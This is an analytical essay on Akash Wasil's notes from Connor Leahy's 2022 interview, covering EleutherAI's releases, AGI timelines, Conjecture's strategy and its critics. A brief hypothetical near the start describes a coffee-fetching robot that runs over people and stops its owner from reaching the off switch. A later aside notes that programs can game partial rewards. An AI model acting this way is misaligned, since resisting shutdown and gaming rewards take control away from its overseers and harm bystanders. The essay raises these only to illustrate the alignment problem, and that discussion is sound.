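# Akash Wasil's 2022 notes on Connor Leahy's account of Conjecture's strategy

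## The post, the interview and Leahy's record at EleutherAI

On 15 September 2022 Akash Wasil posted "Understanding Conjecture: Notes from Connor Leahy interview" on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of risks from advanced AI. The post summarises an episode of Michaël Trazzi's podcast, The Inside View, released that July. Trazzi interviewed Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, a London company then a few months old. Leahy discussed how soon AI might match humans in all areas, why he expected that to go badly, and what Conjecture planned to do about it.

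He assumed his audience knew some terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. Leahy illustrated this problem on another podcast, in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee as fast as possible. The robot would run through the wall, over the cat and past grandma, because its goal gives it no reason not to. It would also stop its owner from reaching the off switch, even if it had no will to live, because it can't deliver coffee without power.

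Capabilities are what an AI system can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. The coffee robot becomes more dangerous as its capabilities grow while its goal stays the same. So people who worry about alignment ask whether any project, even a well-meant one, does more to bring powerful AI closer or to make it safe, and they have asked this about Leahy's work since he began.

In 2019, as an undergraduate, Leahy spent about two weeks on his first public project, rebuilding OpenAI's language model GPT-2. He announced a successful replication, then admitted that his evaluation code was faulty and that he had let test data into the training data. His model was weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2. He had planned to publish the full model until people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, persuaded him that this would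 set a bad precedent. He released it that November, a week after OpenAI released its own.

In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and gave away language models, and Conjecture grew out of it. Conjecture (2022) announced the company's launch on 8 April 2022. Its founders were Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, most of its staff came from EleutherAI, and its stated aim was to scale up alignment research. Leahy led the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the danger of superintelligent AI, according to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*.

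### What the notes can and cannot show

Wasil's post has two parts. A "highlights" section gives the points Wasil found most interesting, under eight headings, and a longer "full notes" section covers the material again under nineteen. Together they cover Leahy's timelines (his estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists), his view of a well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra, and his reading of a long public argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They also cover government coordination, Conjecture's research and its incubator, secrecy, and how the company would make money. Only the full notes have a heading on whether EleutherAI did net harm.

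Wasil opens the post with two disclaimers. The first is that the notes cover only the parts of the podcast that seemed most interesting, and that Wasil wrote them mostly for personal understanding, without trying to capture Leahy's views precisely. The second is that Wasil was summarising Leahy throughout, even in sentences that begin with "I" or "we", and did not necessarily agree with any of it. The first-person sentences are therefore paraphrases rather than quotations, and Wasil may have left out qualifications that Leahy made.

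To take a small example, Leahy said in the interview that he had people he wanted to hire, projects for them and "the management capacity to handle them", and lacked only the money. The passage of the notes that one reader quoted mentions the new people, the projects and the shortage of money, but not the management capacity. The reader objected that money was unlikely to be the only limit, since a new employee also takes up a great deal of everyone else's time. Leahy had addressed this in the interview, though he may well have been wrong about his capacity.

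The transcript and the excerpts that Trazzi posted on 22 July are therefore better evidence of Leahy's wording than the notes are. The notes are still good evidence of which topics came up and what an interested listener took away. *Conjecture (org)*, LessWrong's index of writing about the company, lists both the excerpts and the notes, the latter under the account name Orpheus16.

### Did EleutherAI do net harm?

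Leahy says the group began as a joke. Stuck at home during the pandemic, he suggested on a machine-learning chat server that it would be fun to build something like GPT-3, the very large language model that OpenAI had just described in a paper. Someone replied, "This, but unironically." The volunteers assembled the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text weighted towards scientific and technical writing. They trained their first models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, on chips that Google lent for research. For a larger model, GPT-NeoX, they used hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave in exchange for helping to test its machines. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3.

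Anyone could download these models, while OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind a paid interface and cited safety. *Why Release a Large Language Model* sets out EleutherAI's defence, much of which Leahy repeated to Trazzi. It first claims that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could follow by taking a known design and making it much bigger. OpenAI itself put its lead over imitators at about six months at best. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them.

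Safety researchers are in a different position. Training a large model is very expensive, but experimenting on a finished one is cheap, so a single group could pay for the training once on behalf of academics who could never afford it. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, requires access to the model itself, not just to its answers through an interface, and some abilities appear only in larger models. Leahy pointed out that David Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J in a study of how to find and edit facts inside a language model, and that the safety group Redwood Research had worked with GPT-Neo.

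The argument for release assumes that people who would misuse a model could have built one anyway, so release does little harm, and that people who would study it could not, so release does much good. The first assumption is plausible for governments and large companies. It is less plausible for spammers and petty fraudsters, who lack supercomputers just as academics do, and Leahy granted that people might use the models for spam. There is also no reason to think that the most dangerous actors are always well funded.

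The figure of 99% is also hard to reconcile with other things Leahy said. He told the Open Source Initiative that in 2020 only a few dozen people in the world knew how to build such models, all of them inside large corporations, and he compared much of the craft to alchemy. He told Trazzi that most of his competitive advantage came from having built the models himself, because people learn things from running the machine that they can't learn from a handbook. If so, the paper revealed less than he claimed, and an open group that practised the craft in public and shared its data was passing on scarce knowledge. Leahy replied that the charge of drawing attention to large models rests on hindsight, because researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already understood what GPT-3 meant and only the alignment community had missed it. That answers the charge for those three laboratories but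 does little to answer it for everyone else.

Leahy also denied that EleutherAI had ever stood for releasing everything. Its stated policy was to decide case by case and to withhold a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. He told Trazzi that the group had found at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, and the group later published it. He did not name the other, so outsiders cannot assess that part of his claim.

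The rest of Leahy's defence was that EleutherAI made alignment respectable among machine-learning researchers who would have ignored what he called "some dude talking about logical induction". Of five core members who changed jobs as a direct result of the group, four went into alignment. He also knew of several professors who came for the large models and left thinking that alignment might matter. The five were a small, highly committed part of a chat server with thousands of members, so their choices don't show how the group affected everyone else.

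Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had basically split in two, with Stability and its people working on capabilities in one part and Conjecture in the other. Pseudonymous critics of Conjecture emphasized this split later that year. They argued that EleutherAI had helped bring another company into the race to build AGI, that CoreWeave had used EleutherAI's models to sell a commercial service, and that EleutherAI's own alignment research under Leahy was thin. They did credit the released models with enabling good safety work elsewhere.

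This charge is harder to answer than the one about the models. GPT-NeoX was far smaller than a system that already existed, and several richer organisations were building their own, so its release probably did very little to advance the state of the art. But Leahy's 99% is a claim about knowledge, and Stability AI got a team from EleutherAI. Mostaque might have found engineers elsewhere, and most of this became visible only after the interview. Leahy was less certain than his slogan suggests. He told Trazzi that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, though he did not think so, and told the Open Source Initiative that some of the group's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea".

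### Trazzi's estimate

Trazzi made the only attempt to quantify the dispute, in the comments under the interview excerpts. A reader had suggested that Leahy's career fitted an unflattering story in which he kept concluding that the right thing to do was whatever raised his own standing. The reader soon retracted the comment as unfair to someone who was doing good, but Trazzi still answered it. Part of the answer was about momentum. Trazzi asked whether a founder should be expected to delete the server once a hobby project has thousands of followers and months of work behind it. Another reader replied that this was a good description of how people drift into creating catastrophic risks.

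Trazzi then listed eight effects of EleutherAI and estimated a range for each with 80% confidence. The unit is the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means that much harm and +1 means enough good to cancel it.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile, which AI companies also train on | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers keener on scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
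| Harm from models the group might release later | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers keener on alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers keener on work with present-day methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A shared space where alignment has high status | 0.35 | 0.8 |

The low ends add up to −1 and the high ends to 3.275. Trazzi gave that as the overall 80% range and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good", while admitting that probabilities do not really add this way. They don't, because −1 is the total when all eight effects come out at their low ends together. If each range is symmetric, each effect has a one in ten chance of landing that low or lower, so the chance that eight unrelated effects all do is one in a hundred million.

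If the effects are independent and the uncertainty around each is roughly bell-shaped, the midpoints still add up to about 1.14. The half-width of the total's range is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, or about 0.84. The 80% range for the total is then about 0.3 to 2.0, all of it net good, with only about a 4% chance of net harm.

However, assuming the effects are independent makes the range too narrow. The last four all depend on whether drawing people into alignment work does any good, so they probably rise and fall together. If all eight moved in perfect step, Trazzi's range of −1 to 3.275 would be correct. Some links narrow the range instead, since a group that attracts more attention does more harm by promoting scale and more good by promoting alignment.

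Both totals are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and modest changes to those guesses undo the result. Halving the four benefits lowers the midpoint from 1.14 to about 0.09, which is almost zero. There are two reasons to reduce them. The list probably counts some of the same benefit twice, because the shared space helped largely by making researchers keener on alignment, which has its own line. Trazzi also wrote of "four of the five core people" changing career, whereas Leahy had spoken of four out of the five who changed jobs. A single missing harm slightly larger than the GPT-3 paper's would also cancel the midpoint, and the list leaves out members who went on to build capabilities elsewhere, as those at Stability AI did.

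## Leahy's AGI timelines and how he thought people should act on them

Leahy told Trazzi in July 2022 that plenty of people in alignment took seriously the idea of AGI within five years (by mid-2027), but that no organisation had fully committed to it. He said Conjecture would, and that the possibility was enough to settle what the company should do, "even if we just have 30% on it happening".

Six months later he gave a longer forecast in a podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). He called it his "joke timeline": a 30% chance of AGI within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, 99% by 2100, and 1% that AGI already existed and nobody had noticed. These numbers are loose enough that the yearly chance could either rise or fall after the first five years. A 30% chance over five years is about 7% a year. Reaching 50%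 would then take about 11% a year if the date is the end of 2030, or about 4% if it is the end of 2035.

He also used two definitions of AGI. The weaker one requires a system that can learn any task at human level or better with a reasonable amount of computing power and effort. Leahy liked to argue that GPT-3 already met this definition, because most office work can be recast as turning one sequence of text into another. The stricter one requires a system that has whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not meet it, but a system that came across the protein problem and invented AlphaFold would. By Leahy's argument about GPT-3, his forecast had already come true on the weaker definition when he made it, so it can be tested only on the stricter one.

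### Where the numbers came from

The best-known forecast of the time was Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime or the total performed over the evolution of brains. She then projected when someone could afford that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and her answer centred on the 2050s.

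Leahy worked in nearly the opposite way. He told the Future of Life Institute that no existing theory predicts which abilities a model will gain at which size, and that he trusted sensible gut feelings and experience more than any theory he knew of. A model's average error changes smoothly as the model grows, but he pointed out that particular abilities often appear abruptly. He thought AGI was two to five insights away, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and that all five could come within a year. He would not say what they were, because a list of what AI lacks would help people build AGI. This is consistent with his views on secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check his estimate.

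Leahy's timelines had once been much longer. In Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM*, a German-language interview from mid-2026, he recalled expecting the problem to arrive around 2040, until GPT-2 appeared in 2019. AI kept doing things he had said were years away. He argued that someone who expects to be surprised in the same direction again should change their mind now instead of waiting for the next surprise.

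Probability theory supports him on this. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so anyone at 20% who expects to be at 40% next year should already be at 40%. The rule doesn't determine how far to move, though. Leahy's repeated surprises show that he had expected language models to progress too slowly. To estimate a date for AGI, he also needed some idea of how much was left to do, which he kept private.

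The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether such a forecast meant betting against the stock market. Leahy compared himself to an assistant who has just found the chief executive dead, when the share price doesn't yet reflect the news because somebody has to be the first to trade on it. He had already seen GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also thought that markets price rare disasters badly, and that nobody could collect on a bet if AGI killed everyone. These are fair reasons why share prices might miss a real danger, but they aren't evidence that the danger is near.

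In Wasil's notes, Leahy made a blunter argument by comparing AI progress to a horror film. He suggested that by the time GPT-3 or DALL-E (OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions) appeared, the audience would surely have started wondering why the characters weren't screaming.

A commenter replied that Leahy's horror-film comparison identifies what would frighten people, not how close AGI is. An audience in the 1970s might have screamed at SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. It followed typed English instructions to move blocks around a simulated world, and could answer questions about what it had done and why. SHRDLU turned out to be a dead end, but the commenter noted that viewers at the time could not have known that. Nobody in 2022 knew whether GPT-3 was a dead end either, though the commenter thought this unlikely. The details of GPT-3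 did give good grounds for thinking it a bigger advance than SHRDLU, but those grounds don't depend on how an audience would react. The comparison also assumes what Leahy wanted to show, because the monster in a horror film is nearly always real.

The heuristic works better as advice not to stay calm just because everyone else is. A false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a closer look, but it does more if an organisation stakes everything on it.

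### When a 30% chance is enough

Leahy's argument was roughly that an organisation should stake everything on preparing for AGI within five years. He put the chance of that at 30%, and thought that preparing for it took different work from preparing for AGI in fifteen years, and that almost nobody was doing that work.

The conclusion can hold even if AGI within five years is unlikely, as long as what a committed organisation gains if AGI comes early is large enough compared with what it loses if AGI comes late. If the chance of early AGI is 30%, the gain has to be more than about 2.3 times the loss (0.7 / 0.3). The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of good done.

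| Invented case | Gain if AGI comes within five years | Loss if it comes later | Average result at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is neglected, and most of it stays useful later | 10 | 2 | +1.6 |
| Committing means abandoning slow, valuable projects | 10 | 6 | −1.2 |
| Five years is too short for the work to help much | 2 | 2 | −0.8 |

Leahy clearly had something like the top row in mind. If a team studies the internals of current models and AGI then takes fifteen years, the team has lost little. But this also weakens his claim that the two timelines call for different work. The more the work overlaps, the less a company risks or gains by committing to the short timeline.

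The bottom row is a bigger problem for Leahy, because he believed much of it. He told Trazzi that humanity would certainly solve alignment if it had a hundred years, but he mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that it would not do so in the time available, with few people working on it and no safe way to test an answer. An organisation that expects to fail if timelines are short needs a reason to think its work could still matter in that case. Leahy's reason was that almost nobody was trying, so the first serious attempt might find something easy that others had missed.

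The argument justifies moving only some of the field's effort to the short timeline, because that timeline becomes less neglected as effort moves to it. Suppose that returns to effort are logarithmic, so each extra unit helps less than the one before, and that success is worth the same whenever AGI comes. The best share of effort to spend on the short timeline then equals its probability, 30%. If Leahy was right that the actual share was close to zero, the next organisation should have worked on the short timeline. He didn't ask everyone to do so, since he wanted Conjecture to be a different bet from the other groups.

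### Dying with dignity

People who expect a catastrophe within a few years may do something drastic and make matters worse, a loss the table leaves out. Leahy thought Yudkowsky had written his "Death with Dignity" post to stop them from doing so.

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April 2022 as an announcement of MIRI's new strategy, and left unclear how much of it was an April Fools' joke. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time, so people should judge their work by how much it improved the odds of survival rather than by whether it would save the world. He measured this improvement in bits of dignity. A project that doubles humanity's odds of survival earns one bit, even if the odds remain tiny.

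Measuring the chance of survival in bits rather than percentages can change which plans seem worth trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and someone proposes a drastic scheme with a 10% chance of raising that figure to 8% and a 90% chance of cutting it to 0.25%. The average comes to 1.025%, so a person who maximises the chance of survival should go ahead. In bits, the scheme gains about three if it succeeds and loses two if it fails, for an average loss of about one and a half, so a person who maximises dignity would reject it.

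Leahy's example of a drastic scheme was blowing up TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He said people arrive at such ideas when they feel something must be done and stop reasoning carefully. He thought that most people are too bad at predicting consequences to act on them alone, and that aiming at dignity does more in practice to save the world than aiming directly at saving it.

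Leahy thought another interpretation might be better. A program that learns by trial and error may never reach its final goal by chance, so programmers often reward it for getting part of the way, a technique called reward shaping. Leahy thought that people such as the pseudonymous AI_WAIFU gave no value to futures in which humanity loses. He preferred to give credit in proportion to how close humanity came to winning, and found this psychologically healthier. He expected to die, and meant to have "a great time along the way".

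Taken literally, partial credit is strange, because a nearly aligned AGI that kills everyone is no better than a badly aligned one that does. One reader of Trazzi's excerpts suggested a literal version in which there are many universes, and coming close in one means that more of the neighbouring ones succeed. Another answered that Leahy had recommended the heuristic in the same conversation because people generally can't reason about such things. His defence, then, was that it makes people work better. That is plausible, but in programming, badly chosen partial rewards can teach a program to collect them forever and never finish. Nobody can measure humanity's odds of survival, so people will tend to count papers, hires and funding instead, all of which can rise while the odds fall.

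### Antimemes

Leahy also had a theory about why Yudkowsky so often failed to persuade people. A meme, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's sense, is an idea that passes from person to person. An antimeme is an idea that by its nature resists being known. Leahy's examples included extremely boring facts, moral intuitions and unflattering truths about oneself. People don't absorb an antimeme when they are told it outright, so a writer has to convey it through fables and stories. Leahy thought Yudkowsky was valuable in large part because he noticed antimemes and found ways to convey them.

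He applied this to Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument about how suddenly AI would become powerful, which MIRI published in late 2021. In Wasil's paraphrase, Christiano was trying to have a scientific conversation while Yudkowsky was trying to convey an antimeme.

One reader of the notes asked what the antimeme was, complaining that Leahy kept talking about antimemes without naming this one and that nobody can falsify a claim that important ideas exist but can't be conveyed. Another reader's candidate was that most people are bad at judging actions purely by their results, so they pick a scheme extreme enough to prove that they are serious and overlook its side effects. That idea is easy to understand, and it is close to what Leahy told Trazzi about TSMC. If this was the antimeme, he had stated it outright, and people who reject it may understand it and disagree.

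A third reader said that "utilitarianism is intractable" is an antimeme only to utilitarians, much as only fans of a style of programming resist hearing that it is complex. On this view, the resistance comes from the audience rather than the idea. The word "antimeme" also covers obstacles that need different remedies. People forget boring facts, and a checklist helps with that more than a fable does. They also resist facts that hurt their pride, which a fable may help them accept, and they struggle to put moral intuitions into words.

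The argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano could also be tested by ordinary means. They compared forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

### The forecast against later evidence

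Conjecture's staff shared Leahy's expectations. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) collected answers from 23 of them in April 2023. Of the 18 who gave a date for AGI, most chose 2030 or 2035, and nobody's middle estimate was later than 2035. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2031 at the time, and Sala warned that this had probably influenced the answers. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would escape human control and cause extinction was 70%.

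A commenter on the *Conjecture internal survey* advised against drawing any conclusions from these figures. Leahy had founded the company to work on short timelines, so it attracted people who believed in them, and their answers would have been much the same whether or not they were right. The commenter thought similar numbers from AI staff at Facebook would have been far stronger evidence.

Leahy's forecast has held up better than the longer ones. Cotra's report was right that scaling up models would drive progress, but its date for AGI "no longer seems plausible", according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026). The podcast put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, based on how long the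 task takes a skilled human. By METR's estimates, GPT-3, the model in Leahy's horror film, had a horizon of about nine seconds.

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks the new Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. The episode may support Leahy's advice to expect the next surprise less than it first appeared to, because the original forecast may have been about right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours that November, though on a new and harder set of tasks that is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

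Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they will reach about 125 hours, or three working weeks, by July 2027. Leahy's stricter definition requires more, since a DeepMind team took years to invent AlphaFold. If that work counts as ten person-years, or about 20,000 hours, horizons would reach that length in the autumn of 2029. Fifty person-years would move the date to mid-2030. This crude calculation gives dates near the earlier of the two that Leahy gave for a 50% chance, and well after the five-year window.

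It also treats inventing AlphaFold as a very long version of the tasks METR sets, most of which have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a likely reason. Progress sped up in 2024 with models trained to reason at length, and this training works best where a computer can check the answer. Choosing what to invent is a matter of judgment, so the trend may overstate how close AI is to Leahy's standard.

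But AI's growing role in its own development suggests shorter timelines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. In a commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reckoned that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself without human help, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong.

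Leahy expects much the same. In mid-2026 he told Everlast AI that fast self-improvement of this kind was "quite possible within the next 18 months", or by about the end of 2027. He thought superintelligence (AI more competent than all of humanity combined) would probably come in the first half of the next five years. His dates have stayed roughly where they were, whereas some forecasters always put AGI the same number of years away. Over the same period, the event he is predicting has become more extreme.

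Leahy gave a 30% chance that AGI in his stricter sense would arrive by mid-2027. If it has not, that will not show his forecast was wrong, because he thought that outcome more likely. It would favour the forecast of a sceptic who had given AGI a 5% chance by only about 1.4 to 1, since the sceptic would have given 95% to its not arriving and Leahy gave 70%. If it does arrive by then, the ratio will be 6 to 1 in Leahy's favour.

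## Conjecture's theory of change: many uncorrelated bets, funded as a company

Leahy thought alignment was hard but solvable, and that nobody yet knew which approach would work. He told Trazzi that the answer might be close, since many problems baffled everyone until someone found an idea that now seems simple. So he wanted many different attempts. "If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he said. Conjecture would use its money to set up small research teams, give each one engineers, computers and administrative help, and have them try different approaches.

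He gave a target in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), a question session the company held just after its launch. He wanted to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, and to do so repeatedly. If each person cost $500,000 a year including computing (an invented figure), a team of six would cost $3 million a year, and a billion dollars would pay for about 67 such teams for five years.

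### Why independence matters

Leahy called these projects "de-correlated bets". Two bets are uncorrelated if the success or failure of one has no bearing on the other. In the hypothetical cases below, ten teams each have a 5% chance of solving alignment, and the cases differ only in how correlated the teams' results are.

| How the ten bets are connected | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
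| They are independent | 40% |
| They share an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, and each succeeds 10% of the time if it is | 33% |
| They all stand or fall together | 5% |

In the first case, all ten teams fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the second, the teams share an assumption, which might be that AGI will be a neural network like today's. The assumption is true half the time, and when it is true, at least one team succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

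Adding an eleventh team to the ten in the second case would raise the overall chance of success by about 1.7 percentage points if the new team shared their assumption, and by 3.4 if it had the same 5% chance but didn't depend on the assumption. An unusual approach can therefore be about half as promising as the popular ones and still be worth as much to the field, which is a good reason for a new group not to copy the existing ones.

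The calculation treats the problem as solved once one team has a solution, but people also have to recognise which solution works. A drug company that tests ten compounds can run trials to find the one that works. Leahy believed nobody could safely run the equivalent trial on AGI. If one team has a real solution, three others have proposals that look just as good, and a developer picks one of the four at random, the 40% chance of success falls to 10%. Leahy hoped for solutions with proofs or strong arguments that a network would never do certain things. Such evidence would help developers choose, but a solution that includes it is harder to produce.

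### How different was Conjecture?

Leahy told Trazzi he was very glad of the work at Redwood Research and at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. But he thought they were pursuing "a very similar direction of alignment research", while Conjecture was doing something very different in London. Its location also gave it access to European researchers who could not move to the United States.

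A reader of Wasil's notes disagreed. Redwood, Anthropic and Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) were all in the same area, but the reader thought their projects were fairly different.

Leahy and the reader could both be right, because different projects can depend on the same assumption. But by that standard, Conjecture was correlated with the others too. At its launch, Conjecture said it was closest in spirit to Redwood and shared Anthropic's interest in interpretability and its belief that making models bigger would keep making them more capable. It also thought the first AGI would probably come from existing machine-learning methods. If that was wrong, much of the work at all three would lose its value.

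Conjecture's conceptual research set it apart. This included new ways of thinking about what language models are and a study of the history and philosophy of alignment. Leahy said in adamShimi's question session that this research gave Conjecture's agenda "higher variance" than Redwood's. Conjecture also trained its own large models, whereas he believed Redwood used public ones. These differences are real but smaller than "very different" suggests.

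Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked in the same session why the founders had not joined an existing group. He pointed out that other groups already had the expensive computing systems, and that splitting researchers among many organisations makes it harder for them to talk, especially if one organisation keeps its work secret by default. Leahy replied that newcomers can't join someone else's laboratory and ask for a team to pursue their own ideas. He said Conjecture was setting up channels to the other groups. He didn't discuss the trade-off that researchers who talk constantly catch each other's mistakes but also pick up each other's assumptions.

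### Refine

Conjecture also tried to create new bets through an incubator called Refine. Adam Shimi, who ran it, thought that no existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution, and that hard scientific problems are usually solved with evidence from many angles rather than by one genius. Most training programmes taught newcomers to follow an established researcher, but Shimi wanted people who would develop research agendas radically different from existing ones.

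Five people took part between August and October 2022, first in France and then in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker. They spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know things about alignment, and the next ten writing up ideas, getting feedback and trying again. Shimi was a general mentor who could criticise any approach without steering people towards his own. Five established alignment researchers agreed to assess at least some of the results.

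*What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022), published that November, scored the programme zero out of five on its original goal. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from existing work. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training first. But Shimi also reported that the participants had published about 25 posts and that all of them said they would highly recommend the programme.

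Zero successes out of five is weak evidence that the idea can't work. If each participant had a one in ten chance of founding a radically new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. One commenter, who rated Refine more highly than Shimi did, also expected very few successes of this kind and thought three months was clearly too short.

Shimi's explanation is more damaging to the theory of change. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) and for readers of LessWrong, so the applicants were too alike, and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. Conjecture had hired its own staff similarly. Leahy told Trazzi that its only advertising was a single LessWrong post, and that about one in three applications was really good. Hiring this way saved a lot of effort, but it was a poor way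 to find uncorrelated ideas, because people who read the same forum tend to share assumptions.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal itself. Training people to find new directions leaves the question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he thought that made more sense if AGI was a long way off. He planned no second cohort and went back to working on the question himself.

### The case for a company

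Leahy gave Trazzi three reasons for making Conjecture a for-profit company: it helps with hiring, it can sustain itself for longer, and success brings in money for further growth. He complained that effective altruists treated charities as the default and expected anyone who chose another form to justify the choice.

In adamShimi's question session, Leahy said the founders had wanted an investment of at least $10 million so they could start quickly. Charitable funders mostly gave smaller grants and were wary of unproven teams with unusual ideas. Leahy had found their conditions far stricter than those of Silicon Valley investors. He said the choice of funding depended on circumstances, and that $200 million a year from charitable funders to work on alignment would change the strategy.

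The early investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Friedman had offered to help EleutherAI in 2021, donated money, and then asked Leahy whether he had thought of starting a company. The investment firm Plural also backed Conjecture through its partner Ian Hogarth, and described alignment as a major unsolved challenge.

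Leahy planned to make money from products built on Conjecture's own models, rather than by building the most powerful models. He thought GPT-3 had already made possible a huge number of useful products that nobody had built, most of them fairly boring, such as software that speeds up a business's internal processes. Separate teams would build these products, so the work would not take researchers away from alignment.

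This was plausible in April 2022, but it depended on customers accepting models somewhat behind the best. Leahy said Conjecture expected to keep up with the general pace of progress without leading it. Keeping up gets more expensive as the leaders spend more, and a rival that rents the best model from OpenAI doesn't have to train anything.

In April, Leahy expected that finding talented people would be by far the biggest constraint on Conjecture's long-term growth, but by July the constraint was money. A reader of Wasil's notes replied that new staff also take up time, a problem that would return in 2023.

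### Who would control it?

From the start, readers worried about conflicts of interest. In adamShimi's question session, one pointed out that Conjecture's website called the company "an artificial general intelligence company" and asked how other developers would know it was not racing them. Leahy said the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. He admitted he had no reliable way to prove the company's intentions, beyond saying what it would do and then doing it.

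Perez argued that profitable products are especially likely to speed up a race. Leahy answered that so many products were still unbuilt that Conjecture would not need to compete on capabilities. His answer addresses only Conjecture's own models. A successful product also shows investors that AI can make money, and they may then fund companies that are racing.

Another reader asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity's interests if it built an aligned AGI first. Leahy replied that any such outcome would be a tremendous win, and that it mattered far more whether the AGI was aligned than whether its owner was selfish. He said no mechanism could guarantee his good behaviour, pointed to his record, and pledged to "remain in control of Conjecture". A reader asked whether he meant the pledge literally and whether the other founders would make it too, but got no answer.

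Leahy's priorities are reasonable if the choice is between an aligned AGI and a misaligned one. But control of a company matters long before that choice arises, for instance when investors want a return and the quickest way to get it is to train a bigger model. Conjecture's answer was to keep the founders in complete control, which protects the mission from investors but not from the founders changing their minds.

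### The critique of June 2023

Two anonymous critics, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, published the longest criticism of the plan in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). By then Conjecture had raised about $10 million and grown from four people to at least 22, which the critics thought was too fast. They thought a research group should stay small until it has a promising direction, as start-ups usually do until they have a product that people want. Growth makes it harder to change course, because managers are busier and people defend their own projects. Progress in alignment research is also harder to judge than product sales.

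Leahy's dice metaphor leaves out the possibility that adding teams lowers the quality of each one. If going from ten independent teams to twenty cut each team's chance of success from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one success would stay at about 40%, so the extra money wouldn't improve the odds. One commenter defended the growth, arguing that Conjecture needed a lot of engineers to stay just behind the best models. Another worried that fast hiring would weaken its culture of secrecy.

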